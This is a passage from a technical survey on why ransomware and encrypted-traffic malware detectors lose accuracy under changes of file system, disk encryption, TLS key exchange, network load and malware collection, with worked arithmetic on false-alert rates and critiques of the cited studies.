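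F1 would make the second failure look mild. With equal amounts of malicious and harmless activity, a false-negative rate of 4% and a false-positive rate of 37% give an F1 of about 82%, but a storage administrator would soon switch off a detector that raised so many false alarms. The two rates also don't show whether the detector still ranks attacks above harmless activity on NTFS. If it does, and all its scores have risen, a higher threshold would recover much of the loss without retraining, but if the scores of the two classes overlap, no threshold will separate them.

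Reategui and colleagues trace the failures to features that measure addresses, transfer sizes and read throughput. Fragmentation, which was heaviest on NTFS, affects the addresses.

Transfer size depends on fragmentation too, because one request normally covers one unbroken range of blocks. The operating system also splits or merges requests before they reach the disk, which can distort even write-after-read counts. If ransomware reads a large piece of a file and writes it back in three smaller pieces, a detector that compares only starting addresses will count one write-after-read. Wang and colleagues instead count every write that overlaps an earlier read, which gives three. Their definition is less sensitive to how the system splits requests, although they introduced it to separate ransomware from ordinary work and did not test it across file systems.

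Read throughput, the amount of data read per second, varies with the speed of the disk and processor, the layout of the files, and other programs' use of the disk. At 130 megabytes per second, a five-second window holds 650 megabytes of traffic. On a disk ten times as fast, it holds 6.5 gigabytes. The same ransomware can therefore produce ten times as many operations or bytes per window on one machine as on another.

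A change of file system can alter both the distribution of features, P(x), and the probability that given features indicate ransomware, P(y | x). For example, widely scattered reads may be a good sign of ransomware where files are usually stored in one piece, but uninformative where everything is fragmented. The correct label for the same feature values can therefore differ between file systems. Including the type of file system in x would remove much of this conflict, because the detector could learn a separate rule for each type.

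### Fuller and older disks

Even on a single file system, the layout changes as the disk fills and people delete files. A nearly empty disk has long stretches of free space, so a new file usually fits in one piece. Later, the free space is broken into gaps, so the file system has to split large files across them.

Reategui and colleagues studied this effect, and Pletka, one of the three team members, describes a similar test on 1-terabyte volumes. A "normal" volume was 52% full and a "filled" one 77%. The IBM researchers simulated aging by taking a normal volume, copying 10% of the files within the test folders and deleting old data. They then trained random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, on 12 features covering entropy, the spread of addresses, transfer sizes and the rate of rewriting.

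F1 and the false-positive rate varied considerably between the three states on EXT4 and XFS. Pletka does not report such variation for NTFS. One possible reason is that NTFS fragments files from the start, so further ageing changes less, but the presentation gives no explanation.

Ageing makes it harder to separate environment shift from change over time. Two disks in different states on the same day are an example of environment shift, but a customer's disk that fills up over two years will also drift away from the training data, even if nobody writes new malware. Retraining on newer ransomware recorded on freshly formatted test disks would not correct for that drift. The simulated ageing was also mild, since it involved only one round of copying and deleting, and a disk used for years in a busy office goes through far more.

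### Workloads that resemble ransomware

False alerts depend on what the computer normally does. Databases are a hard case because they read and rewrite parts of large files all day. Reategui and colleagues used two, MySQL and PostgreSQL, to test how well detectors handle unfamiliar workloads.

The Alibaba study has the widest range of real workloads. Wang and colleagues collected more than 140 hours of disk traces from 13 kinds of ransomware and 16 kinds of ordinary cloud use. They then tested three earlier detection methods designed for solid-state drives or for monitoring below the operating system. The table also shows the second stage of DeftPunk, the detector Wang and colleagues built in response, and a model that combines the features of all three earlier methods.

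| Method | Precision | True-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD-insider++ | 63.1% | 87.5% | 73.3% |
| WaybackVisor | 71.4% | 93.1% | 80.7% |
| RanSAP | 84.8% | 94.4% | 89.2% |
| All three feature sets | 90.7% | 92.1% | 91.4% |
| DeftPunk, second stage | 95.8% | 98.6% | 97.1% |

The earlier methods caught most of the ransomware but also flagged a good deal of harmless work. Wang and colleagues traced these false alarms to two popular features, address entropy and the number of write-after-read operations. Address entropy measures how evenly operations spread over the disk, not how random the data is. It separated ransomware clearly from ordinary storage traffic, but its values for ransomware and big-data processing overlapped widely. Their write-after-read counts also overlapped. A team that tested only on storage traffic would have thought address entropy an excellent feature.

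DeftPunk uses 43 features and draws on three further differences between ransomware and ordinary work. Ransomware reads and writes nearly equal amounts, while ordinary work usually does much more of one than the other. This difference follows from what ransomware does to a file, so it is likely to hold on most systems. Ransomware also covers a wide area of the disk and tends to visit each address only once. Finally, it often changes the first part of the system disk, which holds the data needed to start the computer. This last difference depends on how the disk is laid out and would be absent on a disk that holds only documents.

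Wang and colleagues did not test transfer between file systems, and their benchmark contains only one provider's workloads. Bringoltz and colleagues later reimplemented DeftPunk and trained it on Samsung's data, where it missed between 16% and 20% of the slices of disk traffic that contained ransomware, depending on how they divided the traffic. The two studies set their alert thresholds differently, so shift may not explain the whole difference between their results. Still, the difference suggests that features that work well on one collection of workloads may work less well on another, even when the detector is retrained with new labels.

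### Disks inside files

On many servers, a virtual machine's whole disk is a single file, called a disk image, on the host computer's disk. Reategui and colleagues ran tests with images in qcow2, a common format. The addresses then depend on both the guest's file system, which places a document on the virtual disk, and the host's, which places the image on the real disk. A growing qcow2 image also generally assigns space in the order in which the guest first writes to it, so blocks that are adjacent on the virtual disk can be far apart on the real one.

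A detector in the storage device receives the addresses after all these steps. Alibaba's detector avoids some of the steps because it reads requests as they arrive from each virtual disk, with the addresses the guest used. A storage manufacturer usually doesn't have that option. If several images share a volume, a detector in the device also can't easily tell which guest a request came from, so one machine's attack mixes with the ordinary work of the others.

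Pletka reports that the IBM researchers ran the ransomware Conti on a virtual Windows 10 computer, and the detector raised an alert in less than a minute while also classifying the traffic of 1,000 volumes. Detection through a layer of virtualisation is therefore possible, but one test of one strain on one setup is not enough to estimate how often it would fail.

### Training on more environments

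The obvious remedy is to train on every environment where the detector will run, and Reategui and colleagues also tried mixed training sets. The benefit depends partly on whether the detector can distinguish the environments. Pletka compared the random forests described above with a second version that also received the file system type, which a standard Linux library can identify from markers on the volume. The second version raised accuracy by 3% to 8% and lowered the false-positive rate by 40% to 47%. It also replaced some computationally intensive statistics with histograms, so the file system type may not account for all of the gain.

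Identifying the file system has limits. For a disk image, the markers on the real volume belong to the host's file system, and the guest's may be different. If the computer encrypts the whole volume before the data reach the device, the markers are unreadable. (The next section covers what encryption does to the other features.)

IBM gained more by adding recordings from customers' systems to its laboratory traces, which cut the false-positive rate of a single classifier by 78% to 88%. Like the endpoint traces in the previous section, these data came from where the detector has to work. They are easier to obtain, because a vendor needs harmless examples to reduce false alerts, and almost all activity on customers' disks is harmless. Pletka warns that the labels must be correct. An unnoticed attack in a customer's data would teach the detector to treat that attack as harmless. Customer data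 also show little about how ransomware behaves on an unusual file system, so they help more with the EXT4-to-NTFS failure than with the NTFS-to-XFS one.

Another approach is to design features that vary less between machines. Bringoltz and colleagues did this in early 2025, after the IBM and EPFL experiments. They trained transformers on sequences of disk commands. Instead of cutting the sequence into windows of equal time, they cut it into slices of 16,500 commands or of half a gibibyte (about 0.54 gigabytes) of traffic, so a faster disk produces more slices and not fuller ones. One of their two models, which works on small groups of commands, also rescales the addresses within each slice:

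rescaled address = (address − average address) / typical size of the addresses

The average gives more weight to large transfers. The model likewise divides the time between commands by a running average from recent slices. This is meant to make the input independent of disk size and processor speed, which would address two of the three causes that Reategui and colleagues identified.

The Samsung team then retrained its models without certain features. Leaving out addresses increased the volume of missed ransomware traffic by less than 10% for the model that uses rescaled addresses, but doubled it for the model that uses a coarse version of the raw addresses. A detector can therefore do nearly as well without addresses if it has good summaries of the other features. The first model relied much more on transfer sizes and timing, since leaving out either one multiplied its missed traffic by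 about five. That model does not rescale transfer sizes to the environment, so the third cause remains.

Whether these models work on another file system is unknown. All of the team's own recordings come from Windows 10, using 100 and 512 gigabyte disks and two types of processor. The team varied how full the disks were and whether Windows was indexing files in the background, after noticing that indexing changes the command sequence considerably. Like the older methods, the models did worse on ransomware unrelated to the training samples.

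Many of the harmless recordings also come from different computers than the ransomware recordings. Of the 1,261 harmless recordings, 686 came from public archives, some of them made on servers in 2007 and 2008, while every ransomware recording came from Samsung's own test machines. A model could score well on the archive recordings by recognising the kind of computer, the same problem as with the Windows XP connections in the first section. The other 575 harmless recordings came from Samsung's own machines, which reduces the problem, but measuring how much of the performance comes from detecting ransomware would require separate results for the two groups.

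Hatungimana, Mahmood and Chowdhury (2026) apply the same idea to shared network drives in *A Hybrid Framework For Crypto-Ransomware Detection In Enterprise Shared Storage*. They scale counts of file operations to the number of files on the server, so that counts from large and small servers are comparable. Their detector reached 99.6% accuracy, but they trained and tested it on a single test network, so they have not yet tested whether the scaling helps it work on other networks.

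A monitor can also recover some of the information missing from a stream of blocks. If a computer's disk is served to it over a network, software on the server can interpret the file system's records and work out which files each operation affects. But a monitor written for EXT4 needs new code to read NTFS or XFS, and even with that code, a classifier trained on EXT4's records might still not work on the other file system.

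### From error rates to false alerts

A disk detector gives a verdict every few seconds on every volume, so even a very low false-positive rate produces many alerts. A day has 86,400 seconds, or 17,280 windows of five seconds. Reategui and colleagues report a median false-positive rate of 0.3% in their file-system experiments. At that rate, a volume with only harmless activity would set off

17,280 × 0.003 ≈ 52

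false alerts a day. At 37%, the rate for the detector that moved from EXT4 to NTFS, it would be about 6,400.

Wang and colleagues write that fewer than 1 in 100,000 virtual disks in Alibaba's cloud come under attack on a given day. Across 100,000 disks, a false-positive rate of 0.3% would produce about 5.2 million false alerts a day. An attack as long as BeijingCrypt's lasts about 260 windows, so even if the detector flagged every one of them, only about 1 alert in 20,000 would be correct.

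Detectors of this kind therefore need a second filter. In DeftPunk, a simple decision tree first checks each ten-second window, using features that need little computation. Only suspicious windows go on to an XGBoost model that uses all 43 features. This mainly saves computing power. Calculating all the features for every window would take nearly 56 virtual processor cores per million disk operations a second, compared with 7 for the two-stage version.

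IBM's product instead takes a majority vote over several windows that together last less than a minute. Suppose it uses 11 five-second windows and the errors in different windows are independent. The table shows how often at least 6 of the 11 verdicts would be "ransomware".

| Activity on the volume | Flagged in one window | Flagged by the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, false-positive rate 0.3% | 0.3% | practically never |
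| Harmless, EXT4 detector on NTFS | 37% | 18% |
| Ransomware, EXT4 detector on NTFS | 96% | practically always |
| Ransomware, NTFS detector on XFS | 40% | 25% |

Voting works very well when a detector is right in nearly all windows, but it helps much less after a change of file system. A vote every 55 seconds with an 18% chance of error still produces about 290 false alerts a day. The detector trained on NTFS and run on XFS does worse with voting than without it, because it is wrong in most of the windows that matter.

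The assumption that errors in different windows are independent is also optimistic. A backup or a large compression job can run for half an hour and look much the same in each window. If the detector mistakes one window for ransomware, it will probably make the same mistake in the next ten. A vote therefore doesn't remove the need for mixed training and field data, which can correct repeated errors.

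Voting also delays detection. At a typical rate of 130 megabytes per second, about 7 gigabytes of data pass through the disk in 55 seconds, and during an attack around half of that is ransomware writing encrypted files. In three quarters of the test attacks, the faster of Samsung's two models raised its first alert before the ransomware had written 107 megabytes. The Samsung team set its threshold to allow one false alarm per 50 gigabytes of harmless traffic, or 20 a day on a volume that moves a terabyte daily.

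## What happens to detectors when the encryption around them changes?

Encryption can change a detector's input even when the malware stays the same. If a company turns on disk encryption, every write to the disk looks random, whether it comes from ransomware or a word processor. If browsers adopt a new key exchange, the first packets of most connections get longer. Ransomware authors also change the malware itself by varying how much of each file they encrypt. Researchers have tested ransomware detectors on encrypted disks and on partly encrypted files, but the evidence on the new key exchange comes from classifiers that identify websites.

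### Encrypted disks

Many Linux computers encrypt their disks with LUKS, and many Windows computers use BitLocker. Both encrypt data after the file system has chosen where to store it and before it reaches the disk. A detector in the storage device therefore receives only encrypted data, and nearly every write has close to the maximum entropy. The detector can still see the times, sizes and addresses of reads and writes, but these features vary the most between file systems.

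Reategui and colleagues tested LUKS with the same kind of detector they had moved between file systems. The harmless activity was file conversion, compression and database work.

| Training traces | Test traces | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXT4 | EXT4 with LUKS | 59% | 30% |
| EXT4 with LUKS | EXT4 | 10% | 7% |
| XFS with LUKS | XFS | 0.01% | 99.4% |

The detector trained on unencrypted EXT4 disks flagged 70% of the ransomware activity on encrypted ones, but also 59% of the harmless activity. If ransomware and harmless activity were equally common, only 54% of its alerts would be correct. The detector still relied mostly on read throughput and entropy, and features based on transfer sizes and addresses made its results worse.

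The detector did much better when it was trained on encrypted EXT4 disks and tested on unencrypted ones, probably because it could not learn to depend on entropy and had to find other differences, which also exist on an unencrypted disk. Even so, with five-second windows, a false-positive rate of 10% would mean about 1,700 false alerts a day on a volume with only harmless activity.

Training on encrypted disks is not always safe. A detector trained on XFS with LUKS encryption raised almost no alerts and had an F1 score of 1.14%. Reategui and colleagues don't name the test set next to this figure, but a comparison later in the same paragraph indicates that it was XFS without encryption. The detector relied mainly on addresses and transfer sizes. Its false-positive rate was 0.01%, which left plenty of room to lower the alert threshold, so some of the loss may be recoverable without retraining.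 When a detector was trained on plain XFS and tested on XFS with LUKS, the F1 score was 38% higher than in the corresponding EXT4 test.

The BitLocker tests used Windows 10 virtual machines whose disks were image files on an EXT4 or XFS host. On the EXT4 host, a detector trained on plain EXT4 traces had an F1 score of only 71% without BitLocker, and turning BitLocker on barely changed the score, so the loss came mainly from the move to a virtual disk. On the XFS host, the score without BitLocker was 81%, and encryption lowered it by a further 23%.

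Entropy was still of some use on the BitLocker disks. When Reategui and colleagues divided the range of average entropy into 20 equal bins, 87% of the values for ransomware fell into the highest bin, while a quarter of those for harmless activity fell into the lowest. Encrypted data can't have such low entropy, and they don't explain the low values. These may come from periods with few or no writes, in which case the detector would be learning to tell a busy disk from an idle one.

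Adding traces from BitLocker machines to plain EXT4 or XFS training data solved most of the problem. The resulting detectors did well on every test set for that host, including unencrypted images. Using traces from unencrypted virtual machines in their place lowered the F1 score on BitLocker machines by 11.5% for EXT4 and raised it by only 3.7% for XFS. Reategui and colleagues also warn that traces from simple disk encryption don't prepare a detector for encrypted virtual machines. They give no result for training on LUKS and plain traces together, so the evidence that mixed training works is limited to BitLocker.

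### Ransomware that encrypts part of a file

Some ransomware, such as LockBit, encrypts only part of each file, which is faster and usually still makes the file unusable. Reategui and colleagues tested a detector on real ransomware running in Windows virtual machines. With plain (raw) disk images, it missed 19% of LockBit's activity but at most about 7% of the activity of each of seven other families. With qcow2 images, it missed 16% of LockBit's activity and up to 12% of another family's. A detector using an earlier, smaller set of features, which included average entropy, missed 60% of LockBit's activity on raw images.

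Entropy measures how evenly the 256 possible byte values occur in a piece of data. If pᵢ is the share of bytes that have the value i, then

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The entropy H is 8 bits per byte if all byte values are equally common, and lower if some values dominate, as in ordinary text. If only a small part of a file is encrypted and a detector measures the whole file, H rises only a little, because the unencrypted bytes largely determine how common each value is.

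Measuring small pieces separately avoids this averaging, but small pieces contain too little data for a reliable entropy estimate. A 32-byte piece can contain at most 32 different values, so its measured entropy can't exceed 5 bits per byte even if the data are random. On average, random data have a measured entropy of about 7.95 bits per byte in 4,096-byte pieces and about 7.6 in 512-byte pieces. Kim, Hong and Mannan (2026) explain in *Rhea* that the statistics of encrypted, compressed and ordinary data become harder to tell apart as the pieces shrink. Feature values that once indicated a harmless edit now also occur in attacks, which is concept drift in the strict sense.

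Two recent detectors use other evidence. The first, *ERW-Radar* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), looks for repetition in file operations. Even ransomware that works slowly or imitates ordinary programs has to process thousands of files, and it repeats similar sequences of operations to do so. The detector runs inside Windows and records the time, type and size of each file operation and the process responsible. A transformer compares the latest operations with a longer history to find recurring segments. Because the method doesn't require a particular speed, it might work across different computers better than throughput does, but Zhao and colleagues tested it only on Windows 10 virtual machines.

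Compression programs also repeat themselves, so the detector checks the contents of recently changed files too. It takes segments at random and gives a classifier the share of each byte value, along with the chi-squared statistic:

χ² = Σ (Nᵢ − L/256)² / (L/256)

Here Nᵢ is the number of times that byte value i occurs in a segment of L bytes. For random data, χ² averages 255 regardless of length, with a standard deviation of about 23. For other data, it grows with length. Suppose the byte counts in a compressed file are uneven enough to add 1 to χ² for every 100 bytes. A segment of 65,536 bytes would then score about 655 points above random data, which is easy to detect, but a segment of 512 bytes would score only about 5 above, which is too little to distinguish from chance variation.

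Zhao and colleagues nevertheless report that χ² separated encrypted from other segments at 512 bytes. This is compatible with the argument in *Rhea*, because Zhao and colleagues appear to have encrypted whole files for that comparison, so each segment was either fully encrypted or not encrypted, whereas Kim and colleagues are concerned with segments in which only a few bytes are encrypted. *ERW-Radar* was 96.18% accurate on 132 samples of ransomware designed to avoid detection, about the same as on 778 conventional samples. Its false-positive rate of 5.36% is high for software that runs all day.

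Kim and colleagues check whether changed files still follow the rules of their formats, instead of using byte statistics. Their system does this at scheduled times, such as every night, after copying the changed parts of a virtual machine's disk to a server. Ordinary programs preserve the strict internal structure of a ZIP archive or PDF document when they edit it, but encrypting even a small part of the file usually breaks that structure. In simulations, the system detected nearly all damage to text, PDF, Office and ZIP files, including changes to single bytes.

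A file format's rules are the same on every computer, so a change of machine should affect this method less than it affects one based on learned disk patterns. But the system needs a checker for each format, and a file can look damaged while a program is still saving it, so Kim and colleagues wait until applications have finished writing. A nightly check also detects an attack hours after it began, so the victim would depend on the stored copies to recover the files.

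Both detectors need to read unencrypted files. *ERW-Radar* can do so on a computer with BitLocker because it works at the file-system level, before the data are encrypted for the disk. An attacker who takes control of Windows could try to switch it off. *Rhea* runs outside the virtual machine and is better protected, but it can't check files on a BitLocker disk without the keys. Kim and colleagues suggest giving it the keys, or turning off encryption inside the virtual machine and letting the software underneath encrypt the data instead.

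### Labels for traffic that nobody can read

Labels for the encrypted traffic that network detectors work with are often wrong. Anderson and McGrew (2017) attribute the slow progress of machine learning in network security to these wrong labels and to constantly changing traffic. Their paper, *Machine Learning for Encrypted Malware Traffic Classification*, compares six algorithms on millions of TLS connections collected over 12 months from a commercial malware sandbox and two large company networks. A random forest performed best, but the choice of features mattered more than the choice of algorithm. Linear regression with features that included experts' suggestions easily beat a random forest with a standard set.

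Wrong labels arise partly because malware also makes harmless connections, for example to check whether the computer is online. A researcher who labels everything from an infected machine as malicious will mislabel these connections, and encryption prevents anyone from correcting the labels by reading the traffic. In *Low-Quality Training Data Only?*, Qing, Yin and colleagues (2024) tried to correct such labels automatically, on the assumption that harmless connections resemble each other while malicious ones vary widely. With 1,000 training samples, 45% of them wrongly labelled, their method reached F1 scores between 0.770 and 0.855 on three datasets. The assumption could become less reliable during a change of protocol, when harmless traffic splits into an old and a new form.

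Many useful features come from the TLS handshake, the exchange of messages that sets up an encrypted connection. Cisco's *Detecting Encrypted Malware Traffic Without Decryption* describes a detector that combines the lengths and timing of packets with information from the client's first message. An observer could read the server's certificate under TLS 1.2, but TLS 1.3 encrypts it, as Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Handshakes Go Dark*. An extension called Encrypted Client Hello also hides the real server name and other details in the client's first message. If a detector was trained to use these fields, they will be missing from its input even when the program behind the connection hasn't changed.

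### A larger key exchange

At the start of a connection, the two sides exchange numbers called key shares, from which both calculate the same secret key. X25519 has been a common method for this. Its key shares are only 32 bytes long, and *PQC Migration* (2026) notes that the key exchange fits into a single network packet. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break X25519, and attackers can record traffic now to decrypt later. Browsers and websites are therefore moving to X25519MLKEM768, which adds a second method designed to resist quantum computers.

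The new client key share is 1,216 bytes, of which 1,184 are for the added method and 32 are for X25519. The server's reply grows from 32 to 1,120 bytes. These additions can make a message too large for one packet, which changes the number of packets and the position of everything after them. A classifier that uses packet lengths, or only the first few packets, then receives different input for the same activity.

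Li, Meng and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *The Colossus with Feet of Clay*. Of 2,060 popular websites they contacted, 50.3% used the new key exchange, and 38.6% used TLS 1.3 with X25519. They visited 195 sites 120 times with each method, turning the new one on and off in Firefox. They isolated the effect of the key exchange by keeping the computer, software and network connection the same and by alternating between the two methods, so that changes to the websites would affect both.

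They trained five published classifiers on the recordings to identify which website a user had visited. None of the traffic came from malware. The table gives each classifier's accuracy. Random guessing would be right about 0.5% of the time.

| Classifier | Main input | Old to old | New to new | Old to new | New to old |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUMUL | Running totals of bytes | 77% | 77% | 19% | 28% |
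| DF | Packet directions | 59% | 59% | 37% | 49% |
| Tik-Tok | Packet lengths, directions and timing | 57% | 57% | 39% | 43% |
| ET-BERT | First bytes of five packets | 93% | 93% | 63% | 60% |
| YaTC | Headers and first bytes of five packets | 100% | 100% | 36% | 97% |

Classifiers trained on traffic using the new key exchange did as well as those trained on the old traffic, so the change did not make websites harder to identify. Accuracy fell when a classifier was used on the kind of traffic it hadn't been trained on. Retraining would therefore restore accuracy, but it would require collecting new labelled data.

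Li and colleagues also retrained DF with different inputs to find a feature that still works after the change. Packet length was the best single feature on the old traffic, with 79% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to 43% on the new traffic. Adding packet directions and timing did not help, and on the new traffic the combination was slightly less accurate than length alone.

YaTC's results deserve less weight than the others. Li and colleagues tested classifiers trained on old traffic on mixtures of old and new visits, and accuracy on a mixture should be the weighted average of the accuracy on its parts. For YaTC, a test set with 80% new visits should give about

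0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 36% ≈ 49%

but the reported accuracy is 73%. With 40% new visits, the calculation gives 74% and the report 62%. For the version of DF that uses packet lengths, the same calculation agrees with the reported result for 20% new visits to within 0.2 percentage points. Something other than the share of new traffic must have affected YaTC's scores. The drops for CUMUL and ET-BERT, from 77% to 19% and from 93% to 63%, don't show this problem.

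### Changing the cipher

After the handshake, a cipher encrypts the data. Guan and colleagues tested whether changing the cipher affects their classifier, FLARE, which combines information from packet headers with packet lengths and directions. They used recorded traffic from 41 web domains under the three main ciphers of TLS 1.3. After training on AES-128-GCM traffic, FLARE was 98.6% accurate on that cipher, 64.2% on AES-256-GCM and 71.3% on ChaCha20-Poly1305. It was 77.5% accurate on a mixture of all three, close to the average of the separate results.

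When Guan and colleagues instead trained and tested the classifier on the same cipher, it was at least 98% accurate for each of the three ciphers. As with the key exchange, the websites remained identifiable, but the classifier had learned details specific to its training data.

The cipher may not have caused the whole drop. In TLS 1.3, AES-128-GCM and ChaCha20-Poly1305 add the same number of bytes to each encrypted record, so switching between them should hardly change packet lengths. Other differences between the recordings, such as changes to the websites between visits, could have contributed. Guan and colleagues do not separate these explanations, so their test is weaker evidence about encryption than the comparison by Li and colleagues.

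On traffic from an internet provider's network, a version of FLARE that used only packet lengths and directions had an F1 score of 95.4% in the week of its training data and 75.2% after 47 weeks without retraining. The change of cipher caused an immediate drop larger than that, although the two tests used different data and different inputs.

### What this means for malware detectors

No published study appears to have tested malware classifiers on traffic that uses X25519MLKEM768. Guan and colleagues state that their tests under strong encryption covered websites but not encrypted malware. They also tested FLARE on USTC-TFC, a well-known malware collection, where it was 98.9% accurate, but 98.9% of the traffic in that collection is unencrypted. In addition, the collection's malicious traffic was recorded on real networks, while its harmless traffic came from a traffic generator, so a classifier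 could score well by recognising the source of the traffic.

Malware detectors may not have the same losses as website classifiers. A classifier may need small differences in packet lengths to tell 195 websites apart, while a malware detector has only two classes and can use broader signs, such as regular contact with one server. But malware and browsers often use different TLS libraries, so the new key exchange may reach them at different times. If browsers change first, an older detector will receive long client messages from harmless programs. These messages will look unlike anything in its training data and could cause false alarms.

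Retraining during the transition could also mislead a detector. If most harmless traffic in the new training set uses the larger key exchange and most malware still uses X25519, the detector could learn to treat X25519 as a sign of malware, just as a classifier could mistake Windows XP's cipher list for one. It would then raise false alarms on harmless programs that hadn't been updated, and it would stop working once malware authors updated their software. To avoid this, developers would need malicious and harmless examples of both key exchanges.

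Researchers could use Li and colleagues' design for a direct test by running the same malware and harmless programs with each key exchange, alternating between them, and reporting the true-positive and false-positive rates separately. That would be harder than visiting websites, because much malware chooses its own encryption settings and old samples often no longer work.

### Malicious traffic on a changing network

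Because encryption hides content, many detectors rely on the number and size of connections, which vary with the load on a network. Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *MalMoE*, using a detector that reads flow records, in which a router summarises each connection by figures such as the number of packets and bytes. The detector arranges the records in a graph, with computers as points and connections as lines between them. It works on both encrypted and unencrypted traffic, but they did not test it on a change of encryption.

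In April 2025, a large network operator's lines carried up to four times as many connections per 30-second period in the afternoon as in the early morning. Bytes per packet varied by a factor of up to three. A detector trained on afternoon traffic can therefore become less accurate at night and recover the next day, even if no new malware appears.

*MalMoE* combines two small neural networks. One describes each computer by the average size and other statistics of its connections, which change little if the number of connections falls. The other counts the connections, which works better when their sizes change. A third network takes the whole graph as input and chooses which of the two to use.

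Tan and colleagues tested *MalMoE* on four public collections and one synthetic one, after artificially changing the test data. Its average accuracy was 96.6%, compared with 71.7% for the best earlier method, which had reached 96.2% on unchanged data. But they had trained *MalMoE* on data altered in similar ways, which gave it an advantage. On the synthetic collection, a single network with both kinds of features and the same altered training data was 94.4% accurate, compared with 95.0% for *MalMoE*. Most of the benefit there seems to come from training on varied data rather than from choosing between two networks.

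A test on the operator's real traffic used two and a half minutes of afternoon data for training and the next 48 hours for testing. At 3 a.m., when the earlier method did worst, *MalMoE* raised the F1 score from 0.83 to 0.89 on the first night and from 0.84 to 0.93 on the second. These gains are smaller than those on artificially changed data, but they come from the kind of shift that happens every day in network traffic. The labels came from another automatic detector, which marked about 1% of the traffic as malicious, so the scores measure agreement with that detector and would not count attacks that both missed.

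## Do detectors carry over to other collections of programs and other kinds of device?

A program file contains the same bytes on every computer, so a detector that examines files without running them avoids many of the differences between sandboxes, disks and networks. Its accuracy still depends on which files its developers collected. Vieira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Transferability for Malware Detection*, trained a detector on two collections of files. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it caught 97.5% of the malware in new files from those collections and 35.5% in a third collection that covered some of the same years.

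### From a Windows program to 2,381 numbers

Many public collections of Windows programs use the feature format that Anderson and Roth introduced in *EMBER* (2018). Its 2018 version, a predecessor of the format in EMBER2024, describes each program with 2,381 numbers. They cover the file's size, headers and sections, the functions it imports and exports, its text strings, and the frequency and randomness of its bytes.

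Counts of each possible byte value always take 256 numbers, but the list of functions a program imports varies in length. One program may import ten and another a thousand. EMBER uses feature hashing to represent these imports in a list of fixed length. A fixed formula assigns every name to a position in the list. Suppose the list has ten positions and a program imports three functions, which the formula assigns to positions 2, 7 and 7. In a simple version, the list then holds a 1 in position 2, a 2 in position 7 and zeros elsewhere.

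This gives every program a list of the same length, but unrelated names can share a position. A function that didn't exist when the detector was trained also gets one of the existing positions, and the detector treats it like the names already in that position.

### Traces of how the files were collected

Harmless programs are harder to collect than malware, according to *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (Raff and Nicholas, 2020). The easiest source is Windows itself, but its programs have so much in common that a model trained on them learns to classify everything that doesn't come from Microsoft as malware. Anderson and Roth mention a likely example, a free Adobe classifier that used only seven features, such as the number of sections in the file.

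*Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Malware Classification* (2023) installed every package from the software catalogue Chocolatey on a clean Windows 10 computer and kept 16,611 harmless programs. It left out files that more than three antivirus products flagged, which removed hacking and scanning tools that resemble malware. A detector tested on the remaining files is therefore not tested on the harmless programs it would be most likely to flag.

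A file's age can also reveal its label. The malware in BODMAS, a collection in the EMBER format, dates from August 2019 to September 2020, but the harmless files go back to January 2007. In this collection, any feature that reveals an old file, such as traces of an outdated compiler, is therefore a sign that the file is harmless. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) avoids this by limiting the harmless files to the same period as the malware.

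Packing, which compresses or encrypts a program's code, leaves another trace. In *Beyond the Wrapper*, Mohammed and Zhang (2026) trained five neural networks on each of six mixtures of 8,792 programs. Half of each mixture was packed malware and half was harmless. The share of harmless programs that were packed rose from 0% in the first mixture to 100% in the last. Mohammed and Zhang then approximated each network with a small decision tree to find the features it relied on most.

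When none of the harmless programs were packed, the top feature in four of the five runs was the string "QQSV". These four bytes are Intel machine code that saves the processor's registers. They occurred in 3,018 of the 4,396 harmless programs but in fewer than 400 of the 4,396 malicious ones, because packing hides compiled code. Once the mixture included packed harmless programs, the networks relied mostly on bytes from the digital certificates that publishers use to sign their software. All the networks were more than 90% accurate, so their accuracy did not reveal the change.

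Mohammed and Zhang conclude that such models learn accidental features of the data instead of malicious behaviour. Their conclusion is convincing for "QQSV" but less so for certificates. A signature links a program to a publisher, so it may remain useful evidence in other collections even though it doesn't show what the program does. To carry over, a feature must keep the same relation to the label, but it need not describe behaviour.

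The checks on other models and data are weak. For the first mixture, the published importance scores for XGBoost match those for the neural network to three decimals in all five runs, which is very unlikely for two different kinds of model. On EMBER data, one of the decision trees used only the import of a single Windows function. That import could hardly account for the model's accuracy of more than 95%, so the tree probably misrepresents the model.

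### Testing on other collections

Vieira and colleagues measured how much such differences matter. They trained detectors on EMBER and BODMAS together and tested them on four other collections with the same 2,381 features:

- TRITIUM contains malware that was circulating in 2022, along with harmless files.
- INFERNO contains 1,432 malicious programs made with tools for simulated attacks, and as many harmless ones.
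- SOREL-20M, from the security companies Sophos and ReversingLabs, contains about 20 million files.
- ERMDS contains files from 2022 that its creators obfuscated by altering the source code, altering the finished program or packing it.

The detector that did best on programs from the same collection as its training data used LightGBM, a method similar to XGBoost. Vieira and colleagues selected the 384 most useful features, trained one model on each half of the training data and took a weighted average of the two scores. They then repeated the procedure with ERMDS added to the training data. The table shows the TPR of both versions at two false-positive rates.

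| Test files | EMBER + BODMAS, 1% FPR | EMBER + BODMAS, 0.1% FPR | With ERMDS added, 1% FPR | With ERMDS added, 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same collections as in training | 97.5% | 91.3% | 96.9% | 89.6% |
| TRITIUM | 96.3% | 81.1% | 96.0% | 77.5% |
| INFERNO | 86.5% | 81.9% | 86.2% | 45.2% |
| SOREL-20M | 35.5% | 14.8% | 6.0% | 0.2% |
| ERMDS | 9.4% | 3.0% | used in training | used in training |

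The passage of time can't be the main reason the detector did worse on SOREL-20M. Vieira and colleagues give two date ranges for its files, January 2017 to April 2019 and late 2017 to 2020. Both ranges overlap with EMBER, whose files date from 2018 or earlier. TRITIUM is years newer than most of the training data, yet the detector caught nearly as much malware there as in test files from the collections it was trained on.

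Detectors trained on SOREL-20M itself catch more than 90% of its malware at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, so the features aren't the cause either. The remaining possible causes are differences in where the files came from, how they were labelled and which kinds of program each collection includes. Vieira and colleagues didn't test these separately.

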